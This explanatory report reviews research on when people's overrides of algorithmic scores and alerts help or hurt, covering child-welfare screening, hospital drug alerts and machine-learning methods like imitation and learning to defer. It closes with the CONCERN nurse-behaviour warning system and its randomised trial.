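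### Trials of similar scores

Researchers have since tested whether such scores help workers who remain free to disagree with them. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in another American county. Teams of about five social workers had a few minutes to decide whether to investigate each family, and for a random selection of families they could consult a risk score. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among the children in that selection. (An earlier version of the paper by Grimon and Mills gave the reduction as 29%.)

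The teams achieved this by investigating more of the children who were in danger and fewer of those who were not. They did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score gave them a quick summary of a family's past, leaving them more time to discuss the new allegation and what had changed at home. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the score would have done by itself. They estimated this indirectly because letting the algorithm decide alone was neither legal nor practical.

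In a more recent trial, workers seem to have benefited from following the score more closely. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest risk, and fewer new reports of maltreatment followed. New reports are a weaker measure than hospital admissions, for the same reason that Allegheny County stopped predicting new reports.

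Other studies compared decisions made when staff could see a score with decisions made when they couldn't. In one western county, the software could display the score at morning meetings but not at afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that the morning teams investigated slightly fewer low-risk families, but the effect faded over time. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found fewer missed dangers and fewer unnecessary investigations in Allegheny County after the tool was introduced, for both Black and white children. Rhema Vaithianathan, who co-wrote both papers, led the development of the tool that Grimon and Mills tested, so she has a stake in the results.

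These studies mostly test whether people do better with a score than without one. Only the indirect estimate by Grimon and Mills comes close to showing whether people are right when they override it. But Haim and Vaithianathan's description of their county's tool helps explain why overrides could be useful. The score uses nothing from the new allegation, so a worker who has read the allegation always has information that the score leaves out.

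### Drug-safety alerts

When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software checks the order against the patient's allergies, other medicines, kidney function and age. If it finds a possible problem, it interrupts with an alert, which the doctor can usually override by choosing a reason from a list. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these decisions. Prescribers overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, depending on the study. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors judged from patients' records whether each override was appropriate.

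| Subject of the alert | Share that prescribers overrode | Share of overrides that reviewers called appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Risks to older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Overrides of allergy alerts were usually reasonable, often because the patient had already taken the drug safely. Results for drug interaction alerts vary too much for an average to mean much. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* judged 68% of 496 overrides of interaction alerts in primary care to be appropriate. Many of the others put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure or of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. However, the sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode the most alerts, and the clinics had already tried to remove unimportant alerts.

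Overrides of kidney alerts were among the least likely to be appropriate. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78% of these alerts, and only 29% of the overrides that reviewers examined were appropriate. Most of the appropriate overrides were for patients whose kidney function had dipped only briefly.

Reviewers' verdicts are weaker evidence than arrests or hospital admissions. A reviewer might accept "will monitor" as a good reason to override an alert if the guidelines recommend monitoring, whatever happened to the patient later. Reviewers usually agreed with each other, but they could all miss something that the doctor knew and never wrote down. Only five of the 23 studies looked at actual harm, and all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

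### Why doctors may override nine alerts in ten

A very high override rate may mean that the alerts are bad, that staff are tired of them, or that staff are judging them well. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) reports that clinicians now consistently override more than 90% of interaction alerts. It attributes this to alert fatigue, in which people respond less and less to warnings because there are too many or most are irrelevant. But if 90% of the alerts are irrelevant, a doctor who judged every alert correctly would also override 90% of them.

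Even the share of appropriate overrides can't separate these explanations. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 alerts concern a real danger, and that two doctors each override 900:

- The first doctor overrides at random and so dismisses 45 of the 50 real dangers. The other 855 overrides are right, or 95%.
- The second doctor reads every alert and dismisses only 5 real dangers. This doctor is right in 895 overrides, or 99.4%.

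Both doctors would look excellent in an audit of their overrides, but the first misses nine times as many dangers. A better test is whether a doctor's overrides change with the facts of the case.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that prescribers at a large hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. Many of the alerts were clearly poor. Only about 10% concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, with the rest triggered by related drugs, and in 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug. If prescribers had been checking this, they should have overridden fewer alerts for patients with no record of taking the drug, but the rate for those patients was 98.8%. The rate was 98.5% even when the recorded reaction could have been life-threatening. Doctors told the researchers informally that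 they often choose a meaningless reason to close the alert. The alerts may have been bad enough to justify most of the overrides, but there is little sign that prescribers were using judgement.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes a very different pattern in 2,361 alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Prescribers overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only 4% when the patient had not. They also overrode fewer alerts for patients with the more serious genetic problem. The prescribers were clearly paying attention to the patient, but that doesn't prove they were right, because a drug a patient has tolerated before can still cause harm later.

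In the kidney study, prescribers who had triggered more than 20 alerts overrode about 90% of them, compared with 70% for the others, which is some evidence of fatigue. This could also happen if the busiest prescribers received worse alerts, but reviewers judged slightly fewer of the frequent overriders' decisions to be appropriate, which fits fatigue better.

How often an alert stops a prescription also depends on the design of the software. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions that triggered them, warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. Even an accepted alert may not change the treatment. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many physicians who had accepted an alert later placed the same order again, and counted repeat orders within 48 hours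 as overrides.

### Comparing the evidence

The percentages from courts, hotlines and hospitals can't be ranked against each other. The 90% in the bail study is a share of judges, and a judge in that group may still have made many good overrides. The drug alert figures are shares of decisions and depend on reviewers' opinions. The hotline study has no overall figure for how often overrides were right. These studies do show that overrides can make decisions worse, as most of the bail judges' did, and can also correct a machine's mistakes, as the call workers' did.

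The hotline provides the strongest evidence that useful overrides come from information the machine lacks. The fault removed facts from the score but left them in the family's file, and the workers' decisions matched the correct score better than the one they saw. The evidence that some prescribers respond to a patient's history when they override drug alerts is fairly good, but the evidence that patients benefit is weaker. Extra information is only the most likely explanation for the better bail judges' success.

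Extra information does not by itself make people's overrides right. All the bail judges received the same kind of report, and most did worse than an algorithm that used only part of it. The Alabama doctors could have looked up whether a patient had already taken a drug, but their overrides were almost the same whether or not the patient had. A program trained on override records would also learn from decisions like these.

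Much of the useful information was already in a database. In Alabama, 52% of the allergy alerts concerned a drug that the patient had received after the allergy was first recorded. The software could check for this and suppress the alert, though the researchers warn that somebody would first have to confirm that this was safe. Doctors would then have fewer reasons to override, and might pay more attention to the remaining alerts. It would be harder to give a machine the details of a telephone call about a child, or whatever the better judges saw that the researchers could not identify.

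The missing outcomes also make it hard for operators to improve. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that Allegheny's call workers did not learn what happened to families after their decisions, so they had plenty of practice but none of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider essential. A bail judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but never about a jailed one who would not have committed any, and may become too cautious as a result. Doctors are likely to become less cautious with each override, because most of the alerts they override are followed by no harm.

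## Machine-learning methods: how a system could learn from operators, and where the data fall short

The hotline workers in Allegheny County made useful overrides because they knew things the score left out. A machine might acquire such knowledge by copying recorded overrides, learning from the reasons operators give, or receiving the missing facts as inputs. Engineers can also train a machine to recognise which alerts it should leave to a person. Each method needs data that records of alerts often lack.

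### Copying recorded overrides

Imitation learning trains a model to predict operators' actions from the rest of the record. It takes little work because nobody has to find out whether the operators were right. But Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* that the popular methods assume the learner can observe everything the expert used to decide.

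Suppose 1,000 heart alerts look identical in the record, but only half are real. A nurse goes to the bedside each time and checks whether the patient is shivering, which on this ward always means the alert is false. The nurse responds to the 500 real alerts and overrides the 500 false ones, but never records the shivering.

The model receives the same input 1,000 times, so it has to give the same answer 1,000 times. Let q be that answer, the model's estimate of the chance that the nurse will respond. If engineers score the model by its squared error, then:

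average error = 0.5 × (1 − q)² + 0.5 × q²

This error is smallest, at 0.25, when q is 0.5. Training therefore leads the model to give a probability of 50%, and neither a bigger model nor a million more alerts of the same kind would change that. If the hospital requires a yes or no, either answer will be wrong half the time. A program that responded to half the alerts at random would match the nurse's override rate, but it would miss about 250 of the 500 dangers.

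*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives a similar driving example, in which the training data are purely visual and so leave out car horns. The human driver scores a perfect 1, while the learner averages 0.5 whatever it does.

Imitation is sometimes possible even when information is missing. Zhang and colleagues worked out a way to tell from a causal diagram whether the recorded facts are enough. A model may also be able to infer a hidden fact from events over time. If a nurse overrides alerts because a sensor is loose, a single alert won't reveal this, but a model might infer it from six overrides in a row at the same bed. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the history of events in this way. A related paper, *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025),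 separates hidden facts that the expert can see from disturbances that nobody sees. The learner should try to infer the hidden facts but avoid copying the misleading patterns that the disturbances can create.

A learner does better still if it can act and see the results. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) proves that such a learner can eventually match a better-informed expert's average results if the history reveals enough of what the expert knew and the learner can recover from early mistakes. Methods that learned only from the expert's recorded decisions struggled. Hospitals have good reason not to let a program learn by making mistakes on patients, and there would be no recovering from a missed missile attack. History also would not help with the shivering patients if each alert concerned a new patient.

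Hidden facts can also become more or less common. Suppose the ward turns up the heating, so fewer patients shiver and 90% of the same-looking alerts are now real. The model will still estimate 50%, and nothing in the record will show that it is out of date. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that this kind of distribution shift often makes an expert's records useless for imitation. A learner that also gets feedback on how well its actions work can still reach the best policy.

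### Agreement with staff and correctness

Unlike the nurse in the example, real operators are sometimes wrong. In many hospitals, they override about nine alerts in ten. Suppose staff receive 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are real. They override 900 and respond to 100, including 40 of the real ones. The table compares four programs that might replace the staff.

| Program | Agreement with staff | Real dangers caught |
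|---|---|---|
| Overrides every alert | 90% | 0 of 50 |
| Responds to the same 100 alerts as staff, plus 100 others | 90% | at least 40 of 50 |
| Copies staff exactly | 100% | 40 of 50 |
| Responds only to the real dangers | 93% | 50 of 50 |

The program that overrides every alert has learned nothing and catches no dangers, yet it agrees with staff as often as a program that catches at least 40. The perfect program disagrees with staff on 70 alerts, the 60 false ones they responded to and the 10 real dangers they dismissed. If a hospital chose the program that agreed with staff most often, it would get the one that dismisses the same 10 dangers.

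Training on patient outcomes would avoid this problem, but the bail and drug-alert studies showed that outcomes are often missing or depend on what the operator did.

Some alert software already uses past overrides. Alruwaili and colleagues describe adaptive systems that decide whether to show an alert based on a patient's kidney function, allergies and other drugs, as well as earlier override behaviour. This could remove many useless messages. But if staff override out of habit, the software could learn to hide true alerts that they had stopped reading. Nobody can respond to a hidden alert, so the log would contain no responses that could correct the mistake.

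### Asking operators for their reasons

An override log seldom shows why an operator rejected an alert, but operators' comments sometimes do. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff wrote 85,886 comments on alerts in one year. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the language model GPT-4 could summarise these comments.

The researchers chose eight alerts with 3,919 comments between them. They asked GPT-4 to group the reasons for rejecting each alert and to list three to five typical comments under each reason. Two doctors wrote their own summaries of the same comments. Five specialists in alert design then rated every summary from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written it.

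GPT-4's summaries scored 3.4 for completeness, compared with 2.7 for the doctors' summaries. The two sets scored about the same for clarity, accuracy and usefulness. The study found no invented reasons in GPT-4's summaries. One alert reminded staff to protect patients against blood clots, and some had replied with comments such as "patient up and walking". GPT-4 correctly listed physical activity as a reason. One doctor left it out, and the other took "ambulatory" to mean that the patient was in an outpatient clinic. At the prices of the time, GPT-4 could have summarised a year of comments on 195 alerts for $8.17.

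Comments like these can help designers find a missing fact or a fault. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier case in which staff kept writing that a patient was already on insulin. Investigators found that a logical error made the alert miss some earlier doses.

However, the specialists rated only the summaries. The study did not measure whether the alerts improved or check whether the reasons were true of the patients. Some comments also don't show whether the alert was right. For example, "Defer to primary team" is about who should order a vaccine, not whether the patient needs one. Newer models can probably write better summaries, but they can't recover reasons that clinicians didn't type.

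A more recent approach is to ask the operator for one specific fact at the moment of the decision. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 44 doctors who used a program called MedGuard at a Taiwanese hospital in 2023. MedGuard sends an alert when a doctor prescribes a drug that doesn't fit any diagnosis in the patient's file. Often the drug is right and the doctor hasn't recorded the diagnosis, so the alert suggests diagnoses that would explain the drug. MedGuard derives these suggestions from 1.3 billion past prescriptions. The doctor can accept one, enter another diagnosis or decline.

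MedGuard sent alerts about 10,006 of 438,558 prescriptions, and doctors acted on 57% of these alerts by changing the prescription or adding a diagnosis. When they added a correct diagnosis, they recorded something they knew as data that other software could use.

The study had no comparison group, though, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes MedGuard. Acceptance fell from 72% to 51% during the year and ranged by specialty from 97% among eye doctors to zero among rheumatologists. Some doctors may have accepted a plausible diagnosis just to close the alert, which would make the record less accurate.

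A program can learn from the reasons operators give only if they know why they made their decisions and say so honestly. It would learn very little from the doctors in Alabama who chose meaningless reasons to dismiss allergy alerts. Tacit knowledge is hard to collect even from willing operators, and a comment box is unlikely to draw out as much of it as the detailed interviews with neonatal nurses did.

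### Learning to defer

Learning to defer trains a model to decide some cases itself and pass the rest to a person. The aim is to make as few mistakes as possible overall, whoever makes them. Let r be 1 if the model passes a case on and 0 if it keeps it. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the average over all cases of:

(1 − r) × [1 if the model is wrong] + r × [1 if the person is wrong]

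If a model decides 700 of 1,000 alerts itself and gets 35 wrong, and the operator gets 30 of the other 300 wrong, the loss is 65 ÷ 1,000, or 6.5%. The best policy is to hand a case to the operator whenever the operator is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. If the model is 70% sure that an alert is false and the operator judges 85% of such alerts correctly, the operator should decide.

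A computer can't easily minimise this loss directly, because a small adjustment to the model usually changes no decisions and so doesn't show which way to go. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a smoother substitute that trains the model's answers and its deferral rule together:

1. The model gets an extra answer, "defer", alongside the ordinary answers "real" and "false". It gives each a probability, and the three add up to 1.
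2. For every past case, training raises the probability of the correct answer.
3. If the person was also right about that case, training raises the probability of "defer" too.
4. In use, the model passes on a case when "defer" has the highest probability.

As a formula, the substitute loss for one case is:

−log P(correct answer) − [1 if the person was right] × log P(defer)

Raising one probability lowers the others, so the model learns to choose "defer" only where the person is right often enough. Mozannar and Sontag proved that a flexible enough model that minimises this loss will follow the best deferral policy. Training the two parts together matters most when the model is limited. In one of their examples, the expert is always right about the larger of two groups of cases. A simple model trained on all the cases may do badly on both groups. Joint training can fit the model to the smaller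 group and leave the larger one to the expert.

In the example of the 1,000 identical heart alerts, deferral lets the model use the nurse's judgement without learning it. Half the alerts are real and the nurse is always right, so the loss is smallest when the model gives "real" and "false" a probability of 25% each and "defer" 50%. The model therefore passes every alert to the nurse, and the hospital makes no mistakes. But the model has learned only that the nurse is better at these alerts. It has learned nothing about shivering, and without the nurse, its accuracy would drop back to 50%.

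The method also needs past cases in which both the person's answer and the correct answer are known. A hospital could get these by having a nurse judge a sample of alerts before experts establish the correct answers. An ordinary override log records the nurse's decision but often not the correct answer.

### Better ways to share the work

Recent research has made deferral more flexible. A model trained with earlier loss functions could fail to learn a perfect division of labour with its experts, even when it was capable of learning one. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) gives stronger guarantees for systems that choose among several experts.

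People also get tired, which can make their judgements less accurate. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. The paper presents a model that learns how a person's accuracy usually changes over a shift and tracks whether their recent answers were right. When the person's accuracy drops, the model handles more cases itself.

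They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist whose tiredness over a working week followed a published pattern. They exaggerated the pattern to make the methods easier to compare. The system scored 0.84 on the standard measure of accuracy, compared with 0.79 for ordinary deferral, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a test that replayed the real answers of three people labelling pictures, accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

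Most of the benefit came from accounting for the usual pattern of tiredness. When the simulated image labellers behaved as expected, withholding their recent results from the model reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. Those results mattered more when a person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. But the model learns about the person only from the cases it passes to them, so if it rarely passes any, it may not detect that a tired person has recovered. It also needs data on whether the person was right, which a security team might learn only months later.

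Deferral also wastes information when the model and the expert each have half of what they need. In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) imagine a task with four possible answers, each fixed by a different combination of two yes-or-no facts. The model has one fact and the expert has the other. Each can rule out two answers and must guess between the remaining two, so each is right half the time. Deferral only chooses which guess to use, so it can't do better than 50% on average. If the expert supplies the second fact, the model can be right every time.

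Pugnana and colleagues train one model to work alone, another to use an expert's input, and a rule for when to ask for that input. They tested this on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each examined by several doctors. When the model received only a simulated doctor's verdict of healthy or not, asking for input was no better than deferring the decision to the doctor. When it received the share of doctors who saw each of four conditions in the X-ray, accuracy improved by up to about 5%. Operators may therefore teach a machine more by describing what they see, and how sure they are, than by giving a verdict.

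The machine can also give information to the person. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) trains a system to choose who should decide and what extra information to get for them. It might send one heart alert straight to a nurse and another to a cardiologist with a new blood test. The best choice has the lowest expected loss, counting mistakes, the expert's time and the price of the information.

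Montreuil and colleagues show that an obvious way to train such a system can fail. Suppose one expert has a loss of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while another has a loss of 0.20 either way. The system should choose the first expert and buy no information. But one version of the obvious method effectively scores each expert by 2 × √(loss without × loss with), which gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. It therefore chooses the second expert, because the first expert's score includes the high loss from an option the system has no reason to use. Their own method avoids this error, and in tests on two data sets it had the lowest average loss at every price they tried.

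In many workplaces the person sees every case and makes every decision, so the designer can only choose when the machine should give advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a review in which people helped by an algorithm did better than both people alone and the algorithm alone in only 16 of 53 studies. In their own online experiment, people made 25 hiring decisions about imaginary applicants. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow its advice only when they were unsure, and people who used it did better than people or algorithms alone.

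### Testing whether the record is enough

Before trying to teach a machine an operator's judgement, it would help to know whether the available data could contain it. The statistical test in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, introduced at the start, was designed to find this out. It pairs cases that look alike to an algorithm, randomly swaps the expert's two decisions within each pair, and checks whether the decisions become less accurate. Alur and colleagues applied it to the records of 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. They paired patients who were alike on the nine facts used in the risk score, such as blood pressure, pulse and signs of liver disease, and repeated the random swaps 1,000 times.

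Most swaps don't change the number of mistakes, because the doctors made the same decision for both patients or both patients had the same outcome. But if a doctor admitted the patient who needed treatment and sent home the one who didn't, swapping those decisions adds two mistakes. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine facts, a swap would have added mistakes in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. If the doctors had used only those facts, the two numbers should have been about equal. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 shuffles did as well as the doctors, which is strong evidence that they used other information too.

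The doctors passed even though only 55% of their decisions were correct. Admitting every patient with a score above 7 would have been correct 79% of the time. Part of that gap comes from the doctors' caution. They admitted 86% of patients when only 42% turned out to need it, but they sent home only about 1% of the patients who needed admission. The more accurate rule would have sent home 27% of those patients. Admitting everyone with a score above 1, which is almost as cautious as the doctors were, would have been correct 60% of the time.

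A pass means that no algorithm restricted to the same inputs can learn everything the experts know, however much data it has. It doesn't mean that the knowledge is tacit or that a machine could never have it. Alur and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have asked patients whether they took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't use this information, but a nurse could easily enter it.

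A fail is harder to interpret. It may mean that the experts have nothing to add to the recorded facts, so a good enough model could in principle predict outcomes as well as they do. Engineers should then train the model on the outcomes, since copying the experts would also copy their mistakes. But a fail can also mean that there were too few cases. With only 100 pairs, about 6% of shuffles did as well as the same emergency doctors' actual decisions, so the doctors would have narrowly failed by the usual 5% standard. Operators who override nearly everything will also tend to fail, because swapping two identical decisions changes nothing. Almost 99% of the Alabama allergy alerts were overridden, so very few pairs would contain two different decisions.

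The emergency doctors' decisions were less likely to change the outcomes than the student advisers' decisions were, because a different specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment.

### Using judgement that a model cannot copy

Passing the test shows that the doctors add information on average, but not for which patients. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted 2,893 of the patients into groups whose members were identical on the nine facts. Most of the 669 groups had a handful of people, too few to judge the doctors' skill in each one.

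They solved this by grouping patients more loosely. Two patients could share a group if no model from a chosen family of simple models could usefully tell them apart. This produced just seven groups. Within each, the method uses the doctor's decision to predict the outcome. The researchers proved that, apart from a small approximation error, this reduces the squared error of the best model in the family by at least:

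4 × (covariance of the expert's decision and the outcome)²

Covariance measures how closely the two move together. For the 1,000 identical heart alerts, it is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the error falls by 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, which was the copying model's entire error. Where the expert adds no information, the covariance is zero and the method does not use the expert's decision.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, used the same approach and found that people could improve predictions for particular cases that engineers can identify in advance, even where algorithms did better on average. A hospital could use the method to decide which patients most need a doctor's opinion but, as with deferral, a doctor would still have to give that opinion each time.

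### Supplying the missing context

A machine can do without the person's opinion only if it gets the missing facts some other way. If a motion sensor beside each bed recorded shivering perfectly, a model could judge all 1,000 heart alerts correctly. If the sensor were right 80% of the time, whether or not the patient was shivering, the model would be right 80% of the time. The model could be very simple, because the sensor would supply nearly all the information it needed.

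Many alerts use so few facts that adding one or two could help a lot. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* gives the example of software that recommends a cholesterol test for every man over 35 and every woman over 45 who hasn't had one, even hospice patients, whom the test is very unlikely to help. People who look for such exceptions by hand can consider only a few facts at a time, while a machine-learning model can search many. But if the model looks for alerts that staff rarely accept, it may find exceptions that reflect staff habits rather than patients' needs, so someone with medical knowledge should check each one.

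This approach assumes somebody records the fact correctly and before the decision. An empty field can mean a patient doesn't take blood thinners, or that nobody asked. If doctors tend to ask only when they are already worried, a model may learn to treat an empty field as a sign of good health. Its predictions would then be overconfident for patients nobody had examined properly.

The expertise test could show whether a new input is the missing one. A hospital could record the use of blood thinners for a year, add it to the nine facts, and pair patients who are alike on all ten. If the doctors' real decisions no longer did better than shuffled ones, and there were enough pairs to detect a difference, the new fact would probably account for most of what the doctors had been adding. If the real decisions still did better, the doctors would be using something else that the record lacks, and the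 hospital could ask them about pairs of patients they had judged differently.

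## Hospital trials: warning systems that use nurses' concern

In the example of the 1,000 heart alerts, the nurse never recorded which patients were shivering, so a model had nothing to learn from. Real nurses leave more evidence of their judgement. One who is uneasy about a patient may take the patient's pulse again an hour later, add a comment or hold back a dose, and the hospital's software stores the time of each entry. These entries are a proxy signal, meaning recorded behaviour that stands in for an unstated judgement. A warning system called CONCERN uses this signal, and a large randomised trial has tested whether the system helps patients.

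### What nurses mean by worry

Some hospitals' rules let nurses call an emergency team when a patient's pulse, breathing or blood pressure passes a set limit, or when they are worried, even if every measurement is normal. Byrne and colleagues cite a hospital where worry or concern prompted nearly a quarter of emergency team calls. The signs that worry nurses can be slight, such as a boisterous patient turning sombre or a look in someone's eyes.

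A nurse may worry before a patient's vital signs look abnormal, because the nurse can notice changes that a single measurement would miss. For example, a patient's oxygen level may look steady only because the nurse keeps turning up the oxygen supply. Blood pressure may return to normal after a nurse turns the patient in bed, but more slowly than it did yesterday. Slight confusion is a warning sign in a patient who was alert this morning, but may be normal for someone else.

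In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) had nurses on four wards score their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift, and update the score if their worry changed. The nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations, and reviewers who did not know the scores confirmed 77% of them. The figure was 68% for nurses in their first year and 79% for the others, which fits Kahneman and Klein's view that intuition needs practice with feedback.

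On an average day, a patient had a 0.15% chance of moving to intensive care. At the highest level of worry, the chance was 5.8%, about 38 times as high. The worry itself may have led to some of these transfers, because a worried nurse calls a doctor, who may then arrange one. The reviewers examined only cases that nurses had flagged, so the 77% does not show how many deteriorations the nurses missed. The study also could not show how much of the nurses' accuracy came from intuition rather than deliberate analysis.

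When nurses' worry rose to the highest level during a shift, they called a doctor or other prescriber 98% of the time, but someone came to the bedside in only 43% of cases. Byrne and colleagues found that some nurses are afraid to speak up, and that doctors who want measurable evidence can delay treatment. A system that made nurses' concern visible to everyone might therefore help even if it gave the nurses no new information.

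### How CONCERN produces a score

CONCERN stands for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses. It asks nurses for no extra information. Every hour it does the following:

1. It collects the past 24 hours of a patient's record, including when nurses measured vital signs, wrote notes or comments, gave drugs that patients take only as needed, and withheld scheduled doses.
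2. It selects the models that best fit the patient's situation, such as someone who has been in intensive care for five hours on a Friday night.
3. The models estimate the risk that the patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours.
4. A green, yellow or red icon appears in the list of patients that nurses and prescribers see when they log in. They can open it to see which factors led to the score.

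*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives two examples of the signals the models detect. A nurse might check vital signs every two hours on a ward that requires a check only every six. Or a nurse might withhold metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because a patient's pulse is near 60 when it is usually about 90. A fixed limit might not flag a pulse of 60, but the withheld dose shows that the nurse thought 60 was too low for this patient.

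For vital signs, the model uses when and how often nurses recorded them, not the readings themselves. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021) explain in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* that extra entries suggest a nurse thought something was worth checking. Their version of the model also searched nursing notes for 21 topics, including chest pain, abnormal mental state and general concern.

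CONCERN's developers used records of 217,166 hospital stays to train it to predict deaths, cardiac arrests, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), emergency-team calls and transfers to intensive care. The model uses nurses' behaviour to make these predictions, rather than imitating it as a program trained on overrides would. It learns how much weight to give each kind of behaviour, so a habit unrelated to patients' health should get little weight. However, emergency calls and transfers are also staff decisions, so CONCERN partly learns to predict what staff will do.

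Its developers often say that CONCERN detects deterioration 42 hours earlier than other systems. This figure comes from comparing how well different scores distinguish patients who will have an emergency from those who won't. For a given number of hours before the emergency, the measure is:

likelihood ratio = P(this score | emergency that many hours later) ÷ P(this score | no emergency then)

A red CONCERN score 48 hours before an emergency was about as informative as a high score on two common vital-sign systems 6 hours beforehand. This 42-hour difference does not mean that CONCERN flagged each patient 42 hours earlier than the other systems did.

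### The randomised trial

The trial's results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version, describes the design in detail. The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems in the north-eastern United States. Staff in 37 units could see the CONCERN score, while staff in the other 37 gave usual care without it. Hospital rules for responding to a deteriorating patient stayed the same in both groups. Each health system took part for a year, between October 2020 and October 2022.

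The main analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays. It followed each patient until they went home or had one of the events in the table. The figures in the last column are adjusted for differences between the groups, such as age and other illnesses.

| First event | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted difference in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 35.6% lower |
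| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 7.5% lower |
| Unplanned move to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 24.9% higher |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 (0.37%) | 128 (0.46%) | no clear difference |

In absolute terms, deaths fell from 9.5 to 5.5 per 1,000 stays, or one death avoided for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That would be a large benefit from a coloured icon that adds no work for nurses.

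Patients in CONCERN units also had shorter stays, averaging 6.6 days compared with 7.2 days for usual care. Rossetti and colleagues report this as an 11.2% reduction, but their averages of 157.9 and 172.7 hours differ by 8.6%.

The rise in transfers to intensive care may be how CONCERN saved lives, because earlier intensive treatment can stop a patient's decline. But it also makes the death figures harder to interpret, because the table counts only first events. A patient who moved to intensive care and later died there would appear under transfers, not deaths. If CONCERN led staff to move dying patients sooner, the number of deaths in the first row could have fallen even if no more patients survived. A count of all deaths in each group, regardless of which event came first, would show whether more patients survived.

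A later analysis, Columbia DBMI's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, reports that among 1,013 patients with unplanned transfers, those from CONCERN units were less likely to die in hospital. This is reassuring and could mean that earlier treatment worked, but it could also mean that CONCERN units transferred some patients who were less ill to begin with.

The two groups were also not perfectly matched. The researchers randomised units instead of individual patients, and with only 74 units, chance can leave noticeable differences. Twelve usual-care units were intensive-care units, compared with nine CONCERN units, and usual-care patients had slightly more long-term illness. Adjusting for both differences barely changed the estimated reduction in deaths.

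### The score, the screen and the training

Randomisation gives good evidence that the CONCERN programme as a whole helped, but the programme included more than an algorithm. Staff received presentations, pocket cards and posters, and the developers held meetings with nurses, doctors and hospital leaders. The icon also put a reminder about deterioration on a screen that staff looked at all day. Any of these could have made staff more alert.

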